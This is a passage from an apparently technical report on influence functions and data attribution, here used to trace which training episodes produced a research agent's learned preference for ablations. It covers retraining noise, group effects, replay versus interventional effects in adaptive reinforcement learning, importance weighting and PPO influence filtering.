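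The PBRF supports a claim about the finished model. If an episode raised the second invented agent's margin by 0.05 according to its influence score, then making the finished agent unlearn that episode, while holding the rest of its behaviour as steady as possible, should lower the margin by about 0.05. It doesn't follow that the agent would have finished training with a margin of 1.45 instead of 1.5 if its developers had left the episode out. An early episode might have started a preference that hundreds of later ones then supported. Unlearning the early episode at the end would change little, even if the preference would never have formed without it.

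Bae and colleagues argue that the PBRF is enough for many uses of influence functions, such as finding mislabelled examples. Tracing where a preference came from is harder because the answer depends on the agent's history.

### How long a prediction holds

Schioppa and colleagues are more pessimistic, because they think the straight-line approximation itself fails as training goes on. If two copies of a model train on the same batches in the same order, but one gives slightly more or less weight to a few items, influence methods assume that the distance between the copies stays proportional to that small change. They proved an upper limit on this distance that grows exponentially with the sum of the learning rates over all steps.

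The measured distance also grew exponentially, which is worrying in a way the upper limit alone would not be. For BERT, a language model trained to classify sentences, the natural logarithm of the distance eventually rose by between 30 and 130 per unit of learning rate summed over training steps. At 30 per unit, 10,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.00001 would multiply the distance by about 20.

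To test how well influence scores predict changes as training continues, researchers used a saved checkpoint to calculate the influence of 32 training items on 16 test items. They then continued training from that checkpoint 32 times, each time giving a different training item slightly less weight, and compared the predicted and actual changes after every step. For BERT, the correlation was high after a few steps, then quickly fell and hovered around zero. For an image classifier, it began lower and declined steadily. Differences in data order can't explain this, because all the runs used the same order.

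The result also limits path-following methods, because they extrapolate from a tiny change in an item's weight. If the real effect of removing an episode grows disproportionately over 200 further rounds, even a perfect calculation of the slope won't predict it. An overseer should expect the largest errors for early episodes, because they have the most training after them.

Influence scores that are accurate for only a few training steps can still help fix a model's mistakes. Schioppa and colleagues took mistakes a model had made, found the 50 training items that most supported each one, corrected the items' labels, and trained the model on them for at most 50 steps. With BERT, this fixed far more mistakes than the same procedure with random items of the same label. With the image classifier, the success rate rose by only 2%.

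### When a new seed matters more than the missing item

A random seed determines the chance elements of training, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing the seed changes the finished model, often by more than removing one item does, and it also changes the influence scores. *f-INE* (2025) reports that shuffling the data alone makes influence functions, TRAK and TracIn inconsistent from run to run. It redefines influence as a hypothesis test, so that an item's influence depends on how well a test can distinguish models trained with it from models trained without it.

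Comparing one training run with an episode to one without it reveals almost nothing about the episode's effect when that effect is much smaller than the variation between seeds. Suppose an agent's margin varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.1, and removing one episode lowers its average by 0.01. For the difference to be twice its standard error, the developers would need 2 × (0.1/0.005)² = 800 training runs with the episode and 800 without.

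Mlodozeniec and colleagues conclude that leave-one-out retraining "is not broken, just noisy". A method can have a low correlation with individual retraining runs and still describe correctly how the whole range of possible models would shift. They accordingly define an item's distributional influence as

influence of z = Δ(distribution of f with all the data, distribution of f without z)

where each distribution covers all the seeds, and Δ is whatever measure of difference the evaluators choose. If Δ is the difference between the means, this is the leave-one-out effect averaged over seeds, which is also what the LDS tests when it averages several models per subset. Other choices are the change in variance and the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution would have to move to become the other.

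The item that ranks first can depend on whether influence is measured by the change in the average prediction or by the change in how much predictions vary between seeds. In a small curve-fitting task, removing one data point shifted the average prediction the most. Removing its neighbour shifted the average only modestly but made the predictions vary much more between seeds. A research agent's training data could likewise include episodes that an average over seeds would miss, because removing them would leave some seeds with a strong preference for ablations and others with none.

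Evaluators can estimate these distributions without retraining on the reduced data. They train several models on all the data, use influence functions or a path-following method to adjust each one to approximate training without z, and compare the adjusted set with the original set. Mlodozeniec and colleagues offer a new justification for influence functions that doesn't require a single optimum. If the learning rate shrinks on a suitable schedule and the weights settle in a local minimum, the exact path-following result approaches the influence function, except for a component in directions where the loss is flat. On a small regression task, the correlation between the two reached about 90% late in training.

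The 90% figure is compatible with the fading that Schioppa and colleagues measured, because it is the agreement between two estimates that share the same linear assumption, while the fading is in agreement with real training. The distributional tests also used only small networks and simple datasets.

Distributional influence describes what a training recipe tends to produce across runs, but an overseer usually has just one agent. If only one seed in five leads to a preference for ablations, chance events in the agent's run are part of the explanation, and a ranking of episodes by average effect will not include them.

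### Why effects don't add up

Removing a group of items can make the effect easier to distinguish from the noise. In the example above, a group that lowers the margin by 0.2 would need only two runs with it and two without. Basu and colleagues recommend groups for large models for this reason. However, the usual estimate of a group's effect, the sum of its members' scores, can be far off.

Suppose the ten outcomes are five of 1.0 and five of 0.2, which again average 0.6. The influence function predicts that removing any one of the high outcomes will change the average by −0.04, so removing all five will change it by −0.20. The actual change is −0.40, because the remaining outcomes average 0.2. Each removal gives the remaining outcomes more weight, so the next removal changes the average more.

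*On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) found that, across many real datasets and types of group, the predicted effects of removing a group of training examples correlated strongly with the actual effects but consistently underestimated them. When a group is added instead, the predictions tend to be too large. The paper's theoretical analysis shows that neither the correlation nor the underestimation has to hold in general, and it leaves neural networks as an open question.

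Items in a group can also interact, so the sum of their individual removal effects can differ from the effect of removing the whole group. The sum is too small for near-copies, such as the 50 similar ablations described earlier, because the agent can still learn the lesson from the remaining copies when one is removed. The sum is too large when the agent needs two episodes together to learn a lesson, because removing either one has the full effect and the sum counts that effect twice.

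Bae and colleagues found that the linearisation error rose sharply as they removed a larger share of the data, and the warm-start gap also grew. A group of episodes large enough to have a measurable effect may therefore be too large for the formula to predict that effect accurately, while the effect of a single episode may be too small to measure. A group size in between may avoid both problems, but the right size depends on the model, and developers would have to try several to find it.

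### Tests on language models

Few retraining tests exist for language models, and they show modest accuracy. In the *LoRIF* comparison on GPT-2 small, EK-FAC had an LDS of 0.39. If the values are roughly normally distributed, a method with that score puts two random subsets of the data in the right order about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The paired models in *Under the Influence*, trained with and without the sentences that contain a given property, allow an easier check: whether the top-scoring sentences are the relevant ones. The researchers trained these GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens and kept only the test questions that the full model got right and the reduced model got wrong, so that the removed sentences had demonstrably mattered. Finally they scored about 5 million training sentences and counted how many of the top ten contained the property:

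| Property | Share of top ten, best influence method |
|---|---|
| "There are few cars" and similar | up to 86% |
| Word order in "which" questions | up to 51% |
| "Anymore" and similar words | up to 51% |
| "Himself" and similar words | up to 30% |
| Facts, mixed public-domain text | up to 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | up to 26% |

K-FAC, a version of EK-FAC without the eigenvalue correction, did best on grammar, and TrackStar did best on facts. Plain gradient similarity was the weakest throughout. But word matching with BM25 found sentences with "himself" perfectly, so for that property the gradient methods did worse while using more compute.

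Some of the apparent misses may not be errors, because many of the other top sentences contained part of the pattern, such as "the boy hurt his knee" for a question about "the boy hurt himself". Dai and colleagues showed by retraining that such indirect evidence can matter. The study that produced these rankings did not remove the top-scoring sentences and retrain, and it used one seed per setting, so it shows that the rankings are relevant but not that they predict the effect of removal.

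In its experiments on facts, removing the sentences that linked the two names in a fact, along with mentions of the rarer names, lowered accuracy by only 3 to 4 percentage points. Of the 3,221 facts with enough support in Wikipedia's text, the full model had learned only 261 that the model trained on the reduced text had not. If a research preference likewise survived the removal of every episode that seemed to teach it, a short list of responsible episodes would be wrong however accurate the scores were.

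*MAGIC* aims for much higher accuracy and describes its attribution as "near-optimal" in its full title. It differentiates through one particular training run, including that run's random choices, which removes the errors that come from ignoring the training path. *Under the Influence* left it out because it scales poorly to many test questions. That would be less of a problem for an overseer with one target, such as the average margin over matched pairs. The developers would still need to be able to reconstruct the whole run, and the prediction would apply only to that run's seed.

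### Uses that this accuracy supports

Influence scores are accurate enough to help an overseer decide which episodes to read first. If 20 of the 50 top-scoring episodes are large runs that crashed on a full disk, the overseer has good reason to suspect that those crashes shaped the agent's preference, and to remove them as a group in a retraining test. A ranking that is only somewhat better than chance can still save a lot of work when the log has 100,000 entries and checking a wrong lead takes a few minutes of reading.

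Developers can also use influence scores to guide a repair. Much as Schioppa and colleagues corrected labels, developers could regrade the crashed runs, train the agent on them for a few steps, and measure the margin again. A lower margin would show that the repair works on the finished agent, but not that the crashes had caused the preference.

The scores aren't accurate enough to support statements such as "this episode accounts for 12% of the preference", because their sizes are less reliable than their order and the effects aren't additive. A low score also doesn't show that an episode didn't contribute, because the order was unreliable below the top of the list even in the small network where the top scores were accurate.

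## When the agent's choices determine its later training data

When an agent runs its own experiments, each episode changes its weights, and the changed weights affect which experiments it runs next. Removing an episode can therefore change the later ones, whereas removing an item from a fixed dataset leaves the other items unchanged. This means an early episode can shape a preference by leading to later episodes that would not otherwise have happened. Liu and colleagues call influence through later weight updates the optimisation effect, and influence through the choice of later data the sampling effect.

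Suppose an agent's first three large runs crash because a disk is full. The training updates make large runs less probable, which is the optimisation effect. The agent then runs mostly ablations, and the successful ones strengthen the preference further. It also rarely tries another large run, so it doesn't find out that they work once someone has cleared the disk. Both consequences are part of the sampling effect. An attribution method that treats the later log as fixed would credit much of the preference to the successful ablations, although the agent ran many of them only because of the crashes.

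The same problem arises outside reinforcement learning. *Performative Prediction* (2023) describes supervised models whose predictions change the population they are about, so the data distribution depends on which model is in use.

### Two ways to remove an episode

*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, a theoretical paper by Amit Kiran Rege, defines two effects of removing an episode. In the terms used here, with f as the target function, they are

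replay effect = f(agent that skips the episode's update, then trains on the recorded later data) − f(actual agent)

interventional effect = average f if the agent skips the update and collects its later data anew − average f if it makes the update and collects its later data anew

The averages are over everything that could vary by chance after the episode, such as the agent's choices and the results of its experiments. In both cases, a negative value means the episode had been raising f.

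Removal here means that the agent ran the experiment and saw the result, but training gave the episode no weight. An agent that keeps notes would still have its notes on the episode. With group-relative advantages, the episode's grade would presumably still count towards the group's average. This changes the result for episode B in the first worked example, where leaving B out altogether raised p from 0.519 to 0.522, but setting only its update to zero would lower p to 0.517.

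The interventional effect holds fixed everything up to and including the episode, and nothing after it. Fixing the later data too would give the replay effect, while fixing less would average over runs in which the episode never happened. Two identical ablations in rounds 5 and 200 therefore count as separate episodes for attribution, because the agent and its future differ between the two rounds.

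If the later data don't depend on the agent, for example because people choose and write all the later experiments, the interventional effect equals the average replay effect. Otherwise the two can differ. Developers need the replay effect if they plan to delete some episodes and retrain on the rest of the log. They need the interventional effect to find out whether the preference would have formed if the agent had not learned from the crashes.

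### A two-round example

The two effects can have opposite signs even in a very simple case. An invented agent chooses between an ablation and a large run in each of two rounds, and both options always earn a reward of 1. The probability p of choosing the ablation starts at 0.5. The update rule is the one Rege uses for a two-armed bandit, a standard model of repeated choice between two options:

after an ablation: new log-odds = old log-odds + η × reward / p

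after a large run: new log-odds = old log-odds − η × reward / (1 − p)

where η is the learning rate and the log-odds are those of choosing the ablation. Dividing by the probability of the chosen option gives rare choices a larger push, which makes up for their rarity. The learning rate is 0.1 in round 1 and 3 in round 2, which is extremely high. The agent chooses the ablation in round 1.

| | With the round-1 episode | Without it |
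|---|---|---|
| p after round 1 | 0.550 | 0.500 |
| Final p if round 2 is an ablation | 0.9965 | 0.9975 |
| Final p if round 2 is a large run | 0.0016 | 0.0025 |
| Expected final p if the agent chooses again in round 2 | 0.549 | 0.500 |

On either fixed record, removing the episode raises the final p by about 0.001. When the agent collects round 2 again, removing the episode lowers the expected final p by 0.049.

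The replay effect is positive because the push is divided by p. If round 2 was an ablation, the actual agent enters the round with log-odds of 0.20, gets a push of 3/0.55 = 5.46, and ends at 5.66. Without the first episode, the agent enters with log-odds of 0 and gives the ablation a lower probability, so it gets a larger push of 3/0.5 = 6.00 and ends higher, at 6.00. If round 2 was a large run, the agent without the episode gets a downward push of 6.00 instead of 6.66 and ends at −6.00 instead of −6.46.

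The interventional effect is negative because the second choice almost completely determines the final preference. A second ablation takes p close to 1, and a large run takes it close to 0. The expected final p is therefore roughly the chance that the second choice is an ablation, which is 55% with the first episode and 50% without it. The first ablation raised the agent's expected preference for ablations by about five percentage points, but someone who looked only at the fixed record would conclude that it had slightly weakened that preference.

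### Expected replay plus a shift in later data

Rege proves that the interventional effect is the sum of two terms:

interventional effect = expected replay effect + Σ (change in the probability of future c) × f(final agent after c)

where the sum is over every possible course c of the later data. The theorem concerns a very small change in the episode's weight. For complete removal, the equation also holds if f in the sum refers to the agent that skipped the episode.

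In the two-round example, the expected replay effect is +0.001. Removal lowers the probability of a second ablation by 0.0498 and raises the probability of a large run by the same amount. The other term is therefore −0.0498 × 0.9975 + 0.0498 × 0.0025 = −0.0496. The two terms sum to −0.049, as in the table.

The shift term is zero if removing the episode doesn't change what the agent does later, or if every possible future leads to the same final preference. For instance, an agent might try both kinds of experiment so often that it always learns which works better. An early crash could then change many of its later choices without having a lasting effect on its preference.

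The gap between the interventional effect and expected replay can also be split by round. A later round's contribution depends on how far the removal has shifted the agent's weights by then, how strongly that shift changes the probabilities of what happens in the round, and how much the final preference depends on the outcome. If any of these is zero, the round adds nothing. This suggests that an episode affects a research agent's later data most when the agent is nearly undecided between two kinds of experiment, because a small change in its weights then changes the probability of its choice the most.

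### The proof of the sign reversal

Rege proves that the two kinds of effect can have opposite signs in a two-round bandit, but illustrates the result with a case that does not fit the update rule. In that case, the agent chooses the worse option and gets a reward of zero, which drives it towards the better option in the next round. The rule above multiplies each update by the reward, so a reward of zero leaves p unchanged, and removing the episode would have neither kind of effect.

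The proof in the appendix uses a successful first round instead. The agent starts at p = 0.25, chooses the first option and earns a reward of 1, which raises p to 0.5. In round 2, the learning rate is above 1. The first option always earns a reward, and the other nearly always does. If both always earn one and the rate is 3, as in the example above, the formulas in the appendix give the episode an influence on the final p of about −0.005 in replay and +0.27 under intervention, per unit of extra training weight. The theorem therefore holds, but because a later update overshoots, not because the agent corrects a mistake.

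An agent trained with an update rule based on advantages could correct itself as the explanation describes, because the rule would respond to a bad result, but overshooting is less likely. In the single-weight agent from the earlier sections, a later update multiplies a small existing difference in w by 1 − ηA p(1 − p), where A is the advantage. Since p(1 − p) is at most a quarter, this factor is negative only if ηA is greater than 4. With ordinary learning rates, that agent's replay effect would have the right sign after such an update but could still have the wrong size.

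### Small learning rates and many rounds

Large steps caused the reversal, and Rege shows that the interventional effect and expected replay get closer as the steps shrink. For the same kind of bandit, if p stays away from 0 and 1 and the learning rate is small enough, the gap between them is on the order of the learning rate squared. The effects themselves are roughly proportional to the learning rate, so the gap shrinks faster than they do.

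Repeating the two-round example with the same small learning rate in both rounds gives:

| Learning rate | Interventional effect | Expected replay effect | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.0494 | −0.0444 | −0.0050 |
| 0.05 | −0.0249 | −0.0237 | −0.0012 |

Both effects now have the same sign. Halving the learning rate halves the interventional effect and cuts the gap to a quarter.

This is less reassuring for a long run, because the theorem holds for a fixed number of rounds and its upper bound on the gap grows roughly with the square of the number of rounds left. If p stays between 0.2 and 0.8 and the learning rate is 0.01, the bound is 0.0008 with one round left. With 300 rounds left, it is about 70, which is too large to constrain a probability.

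The gap can keep growing. When both options always earn a reward, the update rule's average push on the log-odds is zero for any p, because rarer choices get larger pushes that exactly offset their rarity. An early episode that raised the log-odds by 0.2 therefore raises their expected final value by 0.2, however many rounds follow. On a fixed record, each later round instead multiplies a small difference in log-odds by 1 − η on average. At a learning rate of 0.1, the difference shrinks by 10% per round, as in the earlier example of a direction with curvature 1, so after 50 more rounds the expected replay effect is only 0.5% of the interventional effect. Other update rules and rewards would give different figures, but a small learning rate is not enough on its own to keep the gap small. Liu and colleagues found that including the sampling effect barely changed the accuracy of their scores,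 but their test covered only two consecutive rounds.

### Letting later data respond for a few rounds

A compromise is to let the episode's removal change the later data for only the next L rounds. After that, the experiments follow the probabilities they would have had in the original run, but the agent without the episode still learns from them. Setting L to 0 gives the expected replay effect, and setting it to the number of remaining rounds gives the interventional effect.

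Rege proves that the error equals the sum of the omitted rounds' contributions, and gives an upper bound on it. Developers could use this bound to choose L if they can also bound how fast the episode's effect on the weights spreads, how much the later data change in response, and how much the outcomes matter.

Whether a small L is enough depends mostly on whether an early push fades. If the push shrinks by 10% per round and the other factors stay constant, the rounds after the first 20 account for about 12% of the limit on the total gap. If the push doesn't shrink at all and 300 rounds remain, they account for 93%. Schioppa and colleagues measured exponentially growing differences between training runs, and in the single-weight agent a series of failed large runs magnified an early difference. Developers therefore can't safely assume that an early push fades.

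### What existing methods remove

Rege argues that papers on attribution for agents often disagree about which counterfactual to study, not about how to estimate it. The paper classifies them by what they remove, what happens to the later data, and which quantity they try to explain. On this basis, four approaches discussed in this field compare as follows:

| Work | What is removed | Later data | Target |
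|---|---|---|---|
| Hara and colleagues; Wang and colleagues | One use of an item in training | Stay as they were | The final model |
| *A Snapshot of Influence* | A record from the most recent batch | Covers only a short window | An action or the expected reward at a nearby checkpoint |
| Liu and colleagues | One use of a record in one update | Collected anew | The final policy |
| Rege | The weight given to one episode | Collected anew | Any number computed from the final agent |

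An earlier workshop paper that shares some researchers with *RL-IF* kept the later data fixed, so its scores estimate a replay effect even though they cover many rounds. An overseer can't compare scores from two methods without knowing that they describe the same removal. For example, *A Snapshot of Influence* might rank a successful ablation first at round 200 while a full interventional analysis ranks a crash from round 3 first, and both could be right.

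### What replay leaves out

Rege proves that evaluators cannot, in general, calculate the interventional effect from replays, no matter how many they run. This is true even if they know the probability of every possible future of the actual agent and how f would change on each of those futures if the episode had a different weight.

The proof uses an agent with a single weight. After round 1, the weight is 0 if the agent learns from the first episode and −1 if it skips that episode. Round 2 produces an outcome of 1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−γ × weight)) and 0 otherwise, and the final f equals that outcome. The constant γ, whose value is unknown, determines how the outcome's probability depends on the weight.

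For the actual agent, the weight is 0 and the probability is 50% whatever γ is, so the log contains no information about γ. The replay effect is zero because f always equals the recorded outcome when the record is fixed. But if the agent had skipped the first episode, the probability of a 1 would have been 1.8% with γ = 4 and 98.2% with γ = −4. The interventional effect is therefore −0.48 or +0.48, depending on γ, and we can't determine which from any number of replays.

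Attribution requires knowing how the agent's later training data would change if its weights were different. Developers of a language-model agent can already work out part of this by loading the changed weights and computing how probable each recorded action would have been under them.

### When the log is enough

Rege identifies a class of cases in which the log does determine the interventional effect. In these cases, the agent affects its later data only through its actions. Its earlier actions may influence which tasks it gets and how a chosen experiment turns out, but its weights must not affect either directly. The developers must know the training rule and the probability of each action under any weights, and must be able to calculate f. There must also be overlap, meaning that every future the changed agent could produce had some chance of occurring with the actual agent.

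Under these conditions, developers can reweight the actual agent's futures to match those of the changed agent. The weight of a future is

Λ = Π π(action | agent without the episode) / π(action | actual agent)

where Π multiplies the ratios for all later actions. To get the average f without the episode, they replay each recorded future without the episode, multiply the resulting f by Λ and take the average. The unknown probabilities of tasks and results cancel, because they are the same for both agents.

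In the two-round example, Λ is 0.5/0.55 = 0.91 for a second ablation and 0.5/0.45 = 1.11 for a large run. The weighted average is 0.55 × 0.91 × 0.9975 + 0.45 × 1.11 × 0.0025 = 0.50, which matches the table.

However, the result concerns the full distribution of futures, while a developer usually has a single run. The same calculation on one record gives an estimated effect of −0.089 if the second choice was an ablation and +0.001 if it was a large run; −0.049 is the average of many such estimates. Developers could get more futures by restarting the actual agent several times from the checkpoint after the episode. But if they have enough compute to do that for one episode, they could also restart the agent without the episode and measure the effect directly. Reweighting saves experiments mainly when developers want to reuse the same futures for many episodes.

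If the agent's weights affect its tasks or rewards in an unknown way, the log is no longer enough. The proof uses the same example with γ, treating the round-2 outcome as a reward or a task. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) comes to a similar conclusion about supervised models. When a model's predictions can change the outcomes, developers need a record of those predictions, as well as the probabilities of its decisions, to foresee the effect of a new model.

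### Do research agents meet these conditions?

Rege does not analyse research agents, so the following is an inference from the theorems. The model that Si and colleagues trained looks like a favourable case. Training never changed the software that ran its experiments, so the model's weights could affect the results only through its proposals.

A model that grades its own results may break the condition. Skipping an early episode would change the weights, and the changed model might give the same experiment a higher grade. A model that sets its own tasks has a similar problem, because the changed model might set different ones. The log of the actual run doesn't show how the grades or tasks would have changed.

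Developers can sometimes avoid this by using a frozen copy of the model as the grader. If the model writes its grades and tasks as text, they can also treat that text as further actions and record its probabilities, so that the weights again have an effect only through known action probabilities. A separate grader that keeps learning from the agent's experiments, like the one Lin and colleagues used, is allowed in principle, because its grades depend on the recorded data and not directly on the agent's weights.

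The requirement to know the action probabilities is also harder to meet than it seems. In large-scale reinforcement learning, one program usually generates the agent's text and another computes the gradients. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two programs give the same token different probabilities even though they load the same weights. The mismatch is particularly severe for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their subnetworks, because a tiny numerical difference can change which subnetworks they use. An attribution should use the probabilities from the program that generated the text, because that program sampled the agent's actions.

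Overlap can fail under top-p sampling, a common setting that excludes the least probable tokens at each step. The changed agent might use a token that the actual agent's sampler had excluded, and reweighting cannot recover a future that had no chance of occurring. *Stale but Stable* (2026) avoids the same problem in training by switching off such limits, so that every token keeps some probability.

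Even when all the conditions hold, the ratio Λ can become enormous over a long episode. If the changed agent gives each recorded token a probability only 1.001 times as high as the actual agent did, the ratio over 10,000 tokens is 1.001¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 22,000. In practice some ratios are above 1 and others below, and the average of Λ over the actual agent's futures is 1, but its spread grows in the same way. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization*, show that if the ratios for different tokens are independent, the variance of their product is

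(1 + δ)ᴴ − 1

where H is the number of tokens and δ is the variance of each ratio. With δ = 0.001, which corresponds to a typical deviation of about 3% per token, 10,000 tokens give a variance of about 22,000. Developers would need about 2.2 million independent futures to estimate the average of Λ to within a standard error of 0.1.

Researchers who train language models have met the same problem. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) describes the probabilities of whole responses as too variable to use directly in training. Zhang and colleagues reduce the variance by multiplying the ratios only up to the token they are currently training on. That doesn't help here, because the final preference depends on everything the agent did after the episode. Smarter ways of splitting up the product may not help either. In *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via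 Conditional Importance Sampling*, Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019) found that two popular alternatives do not always have lower variance than the plain product over a finite number of steps.

Removing one episode from a long run would probably change later token probabilities by much less than 3%, but Λ also covers all the later episodes. For the 5-billion-token log considered earlier, the variance of Λ would stay below 1 only if each token's probability typically changed by no more than about 0.001%. Yu and colleagues studied a system whose stored log-probabilities had a resolution of about 0.005, or roughly half a per cent in probability, which is too coarse to record such small changes.

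Developers can keep Λ manageable by counting only the choice between an ablation and a large run as an action and ignoring the exact wording. This assumes that removing the episode changes which kind of experiment the agent picks but not how the agent carries it out. If removal lowers the probability of an ablation from 55% to 50% at each later choice, the variance of Λ is a manageable 0.22 or so over 20 choices, but over 1,000 choices it is again more than 20,000. Developers could also limit the analysis to L rounds, so that Λ includes only the choices in those rounds, but they would then miss whatever the episode changed in the agent's later experiments.

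## Estimating the influence of episodes during reinforcement learning

Reweighting an agent's later recorded experience breaks down over long runs, so the estimators tested on reinforcement learning simplify the problem. The simplest ones estimate effects only up to the end of the current training round. Others follow an effect for a few more rounds with a linear approximation. Most of the evidence for these estimators comes from filtering experiments, in which researchers remove data with bad scores from training and check whether the agent learns faster. These experiments don't test whether the scores identify the cause of a preference.

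### Scoring records within one round

*A Snapshot of Influence* studies proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used training algorithm. In each round of PPO, the agent collects a batch of records with its current policy. Each record covers a single step and contains the situation, the agent's action, the reward and an estimated advantage, so a research episode would contain many records. The training program then makes several passes over the batch, limiting how far it can move the probability of each action.

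The data don't change within a round, so a record can't affect which other records the round contains. The method can therefore apply TracIn to one round at a time by summing the terms for the steps in that round that used the record.

The method offers two targets. The action target is the log-probability of one action in one situation. The return target represents how much reward the agent will earn. The true expected reward is hard to use, because it depends on situations that only the changed agent would meet and because single runs vary a lot. The return target therefore uses a fixed set of reference records:

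f = average of (advantage × log π(action | situation))

Raising f means making better-than-expected actions more probable and worse-than-expected ones less probable. The reference records are the round's own batch, so the method needs no new experiments.

The action target is the closer match to a research preference. Evaluators could replace it with the average margin over matched pairs, since computing the score requires only the gradient of f. But the published filtering results all concern reward.

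### Harmful records and wrong advantages

PPO estimates advantages with a second network, the critic, which predicts how much reward the agent will receive. A bad prediction gives the record a misleading advantage. *A Snapshot of Influence* found in its tests that the records with the most negative scores for the return target typically had misleading advantages.

The clearest case is FrozenLake, a small game in which the agent must cross a four-by-four grid without falling into a hole. In some of the most harmful records, the agent moved away from the goal but the advantage was positive, and in others it moved towards the goal but the advantage was negative. The researchers estimated the true advantages by averaging the outcomes of many runs, and found that a large share of the harmful records had an advantage with the wrong sign. The errors were often large.

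A research agent's log could contain similar faults, such as a large run that has a negative advantage only because a disk was full. An overseer would want the score to pick out that episode.

The scores may be unreliable because the return target relies on the same advantage estimates that PPO trains on, which may be wrong. The researchers argue that the combined signal from a batch is still fairly reliable as long as PPO is improving the agent. When one round of training made a simulated driver worse, removing the records with negative scores didn't help.

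The four episodes in the first worked example show what can go wrong. Their pushes on w averaged +0.075, so the gradient of the return target is +0.075, and each episode's score is that number times its own push:

| Episode | Push on w | Score for the return target |
|---|---|---|
| A: ablation, grade 0.8 | +0.125 | +0.009 |
| B: ablation, grade 0.6 | +0.025 | +0.002 |
| C: large run, grade 0.7 | −0.075 | −0.006 |
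| D: large run, crashed | +0.225 | +0.017 |

Only C has a negative score, although it was a successful large run. The crash has the highest score, even if a full disk caused it. If the developers drop C and update on the other three with their recorded advantages, p rises to 0.531 instead of 0.519. Dropping C would strengthen the preference for ablations by removing the only evidence against it. Larger batches are usually less lopsided, but the score still measures an episode's agreement with the rest of the batch, and the batch as a whole can be misleading.

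### Three phases in the formation of a behaviour

*A Snapshot of Influence* also uses the action target to track how one behaviour develops. In a driving simulation, an agent learned to slow down when it was close behind another car. At first, the highest-scoring records had the combinations of action and advantage described earlier (here, slowing down with a positive advantage or doing something else with a negative one), whatever the situation. In a second phase, the top records still had these combinations, but they came from situations where the agent was close behind another car, as in the target. In the third phase, as scores settled near zero, the top records shared no other clear pattern.

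The researchers measured the change with a quantity called roughness:

roughness = Σ wᵢⱼ (Iᵢ − Iⱼ)² / Σ wᵢⱼ

where Iᵢ and Iⱼ are the rescaled scores of two records, and the weight wᵢⱼ is larger the more similar their situations are. Two very similar records with scores of 0.9 and 0.8 add little to the roughness, while scores of 0.9 and 0.1 add 64 times as much. Roughness was high in the first phase, dropped sharply in the second and stayed low in the third. Acrobot, a task in which the agent swings up a jointed arm, showed the same sequence.

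If research agents learn in a similar way, a preference for ablations on image models may begin with successful ablations on any topic and only later depend on experiments with image models. An overseer who searches only the episodes that resemble the test tasks would then miss the episodes that started the preference. But this extrapolates from two small simulated tasks, in which the agents were networks with two layers of 64 units.

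### Removing the harmful records

The same study uses the scores in a training method called iterative influence-based filtering. After the agent collects each batch, the program scores every record once, using the weights from the start of the round. It discards some of the records with negative scores and trains the agent on the rest. The updated agent then collects the next batch.

Across six simulated tasks, the filtered agents needed 20% to 67% fewer rounds to match the performance of standard training. Discarding a similar number of records at random made training worse than standard PPO, so the scores are informative. However, the researchers chose what share of records to discard separately for each task and reported the best setting, which probably overstates the improvement.

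Discarding every record with a negative score often worked less well than discarding only some of them. In LunarLander, where the agent lands a spacecraft, discarding an eighth of these records cut the number of rounds by an average of 28%, while discarding all of them cut it by only 9%. The researchers suspect that the combined effect of several records isn't the sum of their individual effects, so records that look harmful one at a time may be useful together.

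They also tested a cruder filter that uses no influence scores. It compares each recorded advantage with an average of observed outcomes and drops some of the records where the two differ in sign. In FrozenLake this worked about as well as the influence filter. In MiniGrid, which has many more possible situations, it did no better than standard training, possibly because the agent rarely repeated an action in the same situation, which made the averages unreliable.

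The largest test trained GPT-Neo, a language model with 2.7 billion weights, to continue prompts without producing toxic language. Each record was now a prompt with a whole 30-token continuation, and a toxicity classifier gave the reward. The filter removed about half of the records in each round, which cut the time per round from 88 to 45 seconds. Training with the filter matched the best result of standard training in a third of the rounds and about a sixth of the time.

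The results depended on the target. The original return target gave faster progress at first but levelled off at about the same result as standard training. The successful version used the log-probability of the whole continuation and the advantage at its last token, where the classifier's output arrives. Developers of a research agent would face a similar choice if their grader scored only the finished experiment.

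*A Snapshot of Influence* acknowledges that its framework "lacks a clear counterfactual interpretation". It attributes this partly to TracIn, but mainly to the difficulty of tracing how each record affects the data the agent collects later. A high score means only that the record pushed the weights toward the behaviour during one round.

### Following an effect into later rounds

Liu and colleagues removed individual records from LunarLander training and measured the effect after different numbers of rounds. Some records that steadied the spacecraft were harmful at the end of their own round but beneficial later. One-round scores also tended to overrate records from late in an episode. If that holds for research agents, such scores could overrate the analysis at the end of an experiment and underrate the choice of experiment at the beginning.

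Their estimator, RL-IF, follows the gap Δ between the weights of an agent that skips one use of a record and those of the actual agent. It starts with the missing push and updates the gap after every later training step:

- just after the skipped use of record z: Δ = (η/b) ∇ℓ(z)
- after each later step in the same round: new Δ = K · old Δ
- after each step in a later round: new Δ = K · old Δ + S · Δ₀

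where η is the learning rate, b is the number of records in each step, ℓ is the training loss, and Δ₀ is the gap at the start of the round, when the agent collected its data. The matrices K and S are

K = I − (η/b) Σ H(x)

S = −(η/b) Σ ∇ℓ(x) ∇log π(x)ᵀ

where the sums cover the records x in the step, and H(x) is the Hessian of the loss on x. The influence score is the dot product of ∇f with the final gap.

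K represents the optimisation effect, which is how two agents with slightly different weights respond to the same data. The same factor appears in the path-following methods for fixed datasets. S represents the sampling effect. Multiplying ∇log π(x) by Δ₀ estimates how much more or less likely the changed agent would have been to produce record x. Multiplying that estimate by the push from x gives the resulting change in the weights. S does not apply to the record's own round, because the agent had already collected that round's data.

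The single-weight agent illustrates both parts. Suppose an early episode raised w by 0.1, so the agent trained without that episode starts a later round with Δ₀ = −0.1. In that round, p is about 0.5, the learning rate is 0.1, and the actual agent runs one successful ablation with an advantage of +1.

1. On the same data, the gap shrinks by 2.5%, from −0.1 to −0.0975, as in the earlier replay example.
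2. That agent would also have been about 5% less likely to run the ablation at all. The ablation raised w by 0.05, so losing 5% of that push adds −0.0025 to the gap.
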